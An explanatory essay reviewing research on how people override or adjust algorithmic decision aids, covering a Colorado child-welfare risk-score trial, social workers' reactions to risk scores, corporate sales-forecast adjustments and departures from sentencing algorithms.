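*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Small teams of social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove a child within two years. Grimon and Mills linked each child to statewide hospital records, so they could measure outcomes whether or not anyone investigated the family.

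The workers knew that this tool used the family's past contact with the authorities but nothing from the current report. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even when the report clearly alleged sexual abuse and state law required an investigation.

With the score available, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). Children the authorities removed from their homes during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit in advance but not the index, so the evidence of a benefit is moderate.

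Teams investigated about 30% of families with or without the score, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores when they could see the score. But among the children they decided not to investigate, those whose teams had seen the score later came to less harm. Investigations can't explain this difference, so it suggests that teams were better at recognising who was safe when they had the score. With the score, their notes also mentioned family structure and changes over time more often, which suggests that it prompted them to compare the new report with the family's past.

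The law ruled out testing what would have happened under the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best it could have achieved by investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the families whose teams had no score, and divided the children by what the team did and what the score would have done:

- If both would have made the same choice, they used the actual outcome.
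- If the team investigated and the score wouldn't have, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm.
- If the score would have investigated and the team didn't, they reduced the child's recorded harm by a hypothetical benefit, and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

The second assumption favors the score. Even so, children did better when teams used the score freely than they would have under the score alone. This holds unless an investigation reduces harm by at least one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap between removed children and the rest. The best estimate of compensation is therefore positive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

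A compulsory threshold wouldn't have helped much either. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams left alone, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, and 0.1 above when they had it. So teams with the tool were already finding most of the children a compulsory threshold would have caught.

Plain compliance with the tool is an artificial standard in this trial, because the tool predicted removal and did not recommend investigations. Of the children with the highest scores, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, and another investigation might have achieved little. A worker who decided not to investigate one of these children may still have accepted the prediction.

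### What workers think the tool leaves out

The hospital records can't show how a team reached its decision. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, which used a similar tool. Teams had access to the score for a random subset of the reports.

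Workers readily objected that the model didn't account for what was in the current report or how far to trust the person reporting, and that it gave too much weight to old events. In one case they dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the authorities had already investigated the earlier concerns. These are sensible reasons to depart from a score that relies on history.

But the workers also wrongly assumed that the model used parents' criminal records. A worker who discounts a high score because she blames it on an old drink-driving charge is correcting an error that the model never made. The workers found scores in the middle of the scale useless, and they talked only about the score, although the screen also showed the corresponding chance of removal.

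Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. One worker said of the score, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." Workers criticised the tool only when they disagreed with it, which looks more like defending a decision than checking it. Some of the criticisms were right, but the transcripts don't record what later happened to the children, so we can't tell which.

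The timing of the score may explain part of the contrast with the other Colorado county. In Douglas County, teams looked at the score after they had discussed the report and formed a view. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams looked at it after hearing the report but before deliberating. Seeing the score before the discussion can influence which questions people ask, rather than mostly giving them something to agree or disagree with afterwards. Neither Colorado study compared the two orders, and Fogliato and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether asking people for their own decision before showing them a recommendation helps. The Douglas County recordings also date from soon after the tool's introduction, when some workers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials.

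### Adjusted forecasts in four companies

Compensation is easier to measure in sales forecasting, because companies record actual sales whether or not anyone adjusted the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts for *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Staff at each company could adjust forecasts produced by statistical software.

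The companies adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average. The food company's staff adjusted 91% of theirs. The retailer's four forecasters adjusted about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 forecasts to make every week. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of its managers' time.

Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Compensation therefore helped overall, unlike in Goodwin and colleagues' later experiment, in which students who could adjust freely increased the error slightly. But the average combines adjustments that helped a lot with others that did harm.

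Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones had little effect or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large adjustments only when they have solid information that the software lacks, because senior managers will notice if a large adjustment goes wrong. Many small adjustments looked like tinkering. Forecasters came up with explanations for every movement in the sales graph, including the random ones, and a consultant told the researchers that people in meetings tended to adjust more of the forecasts they reviewed early, before they got tired.

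The size of an adjustment is only a rough sign of whether the person making it had real information. A direct test would compare adjustments made for a stated reason with the rest, but none of the four companies kept effective records of the reasons. If small adjustments do badly because people had no good reason to make them, making them larger won't help, as the students who were banned from making small ones demonstrated.

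Downward adjustments improved accuracy much more than upward ones. An adjustment helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the gap between the forecast and actual sales. If the software predicts 600 units and the company sells 640, any increase of less than 80 helps. If the company sells 580, any increase makes the forecast worse. At the companies other than the retailer, more than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, perhaps picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

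They calculate that if the three companies had kept their downward adjustments and dropped all the upward ones, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. The upward adjustments therefore added over 16 points to the average error, several times the overall improvement. Some of that increase comes from how percentage errors are calculated. A forecast of 100 is off by 100% if sales are 50 but by only 50% if they are 200, so forecasts that are too high count for more. The count of adjustments in the wrong direction doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests optimism.

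Banning upward adjustments wouldn't make sense, because the companies run promotions that the software doesn't account for, and forecasters need to raise their forecasts for them. The information missing from the model was often real, but people overestimated its effect.

### Mistakes or different aims

The retailer's forecasters made upward adjustments that raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of these adjustments were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting the most likely sales.

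Suppose a shop sells a product for which demand is normally distributed with a mean of 500 units and a standard deviation of 60. Each unit the shop runs short costs £4, and each unit left over costs £1. The best stock level is then about 550 units, which covers demand 80% of the time, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

| Figure the forecaster enters | Average error (units) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500, the software's forecast | 48 | £120 |
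| 550, after her adjustment | 64 | £84 |

The forecaster has made the aid's output a third less accurate, which a researcher would count as strategy-limited loss, but she has cut the shop's costs by 30%. The real forecasters may not have done this well. They had never worked out what risk of running short was acceptable, or checked whether they were ordering too much. They also called their figures "forecasts", so colleagues could easily mistake them for predictions of sales.

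Store managers can have aims that ordering software does not account for. Fogliato and colleagues describe earlier research by Van Donselaar and others on automated ordering, in which managers considered the cost of handling goods in the store. If a researcher measures only stock, a manager who changes the recommended order to save her staff work may appear to be managing stock badly.

At the Allegheny hotline, the workers' aims are harder to identify. If the displayed score alone had chosen which calls to investigate, at the same overall rate, it would have picked 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. The workers investigated 62% and 53%. They could have narrowed the gap because they valued equal treatment, which would be a difference in aims, or because the calls contained information that the score lacked, which would be compensation. We can't tell which from their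 choices alone. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to the score differently depending on a child's race, which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

When people depart from a decision aid's advice because they have a different aim, that aim isn't always defensible. *Man and machine* describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing, in which race was among the factors that predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. Black defendants received longer sentences, and the review suggests bias as a possible cause. If bias is the cause, it would be correct to count those departures as errors, even if the judges were doing what they intended.
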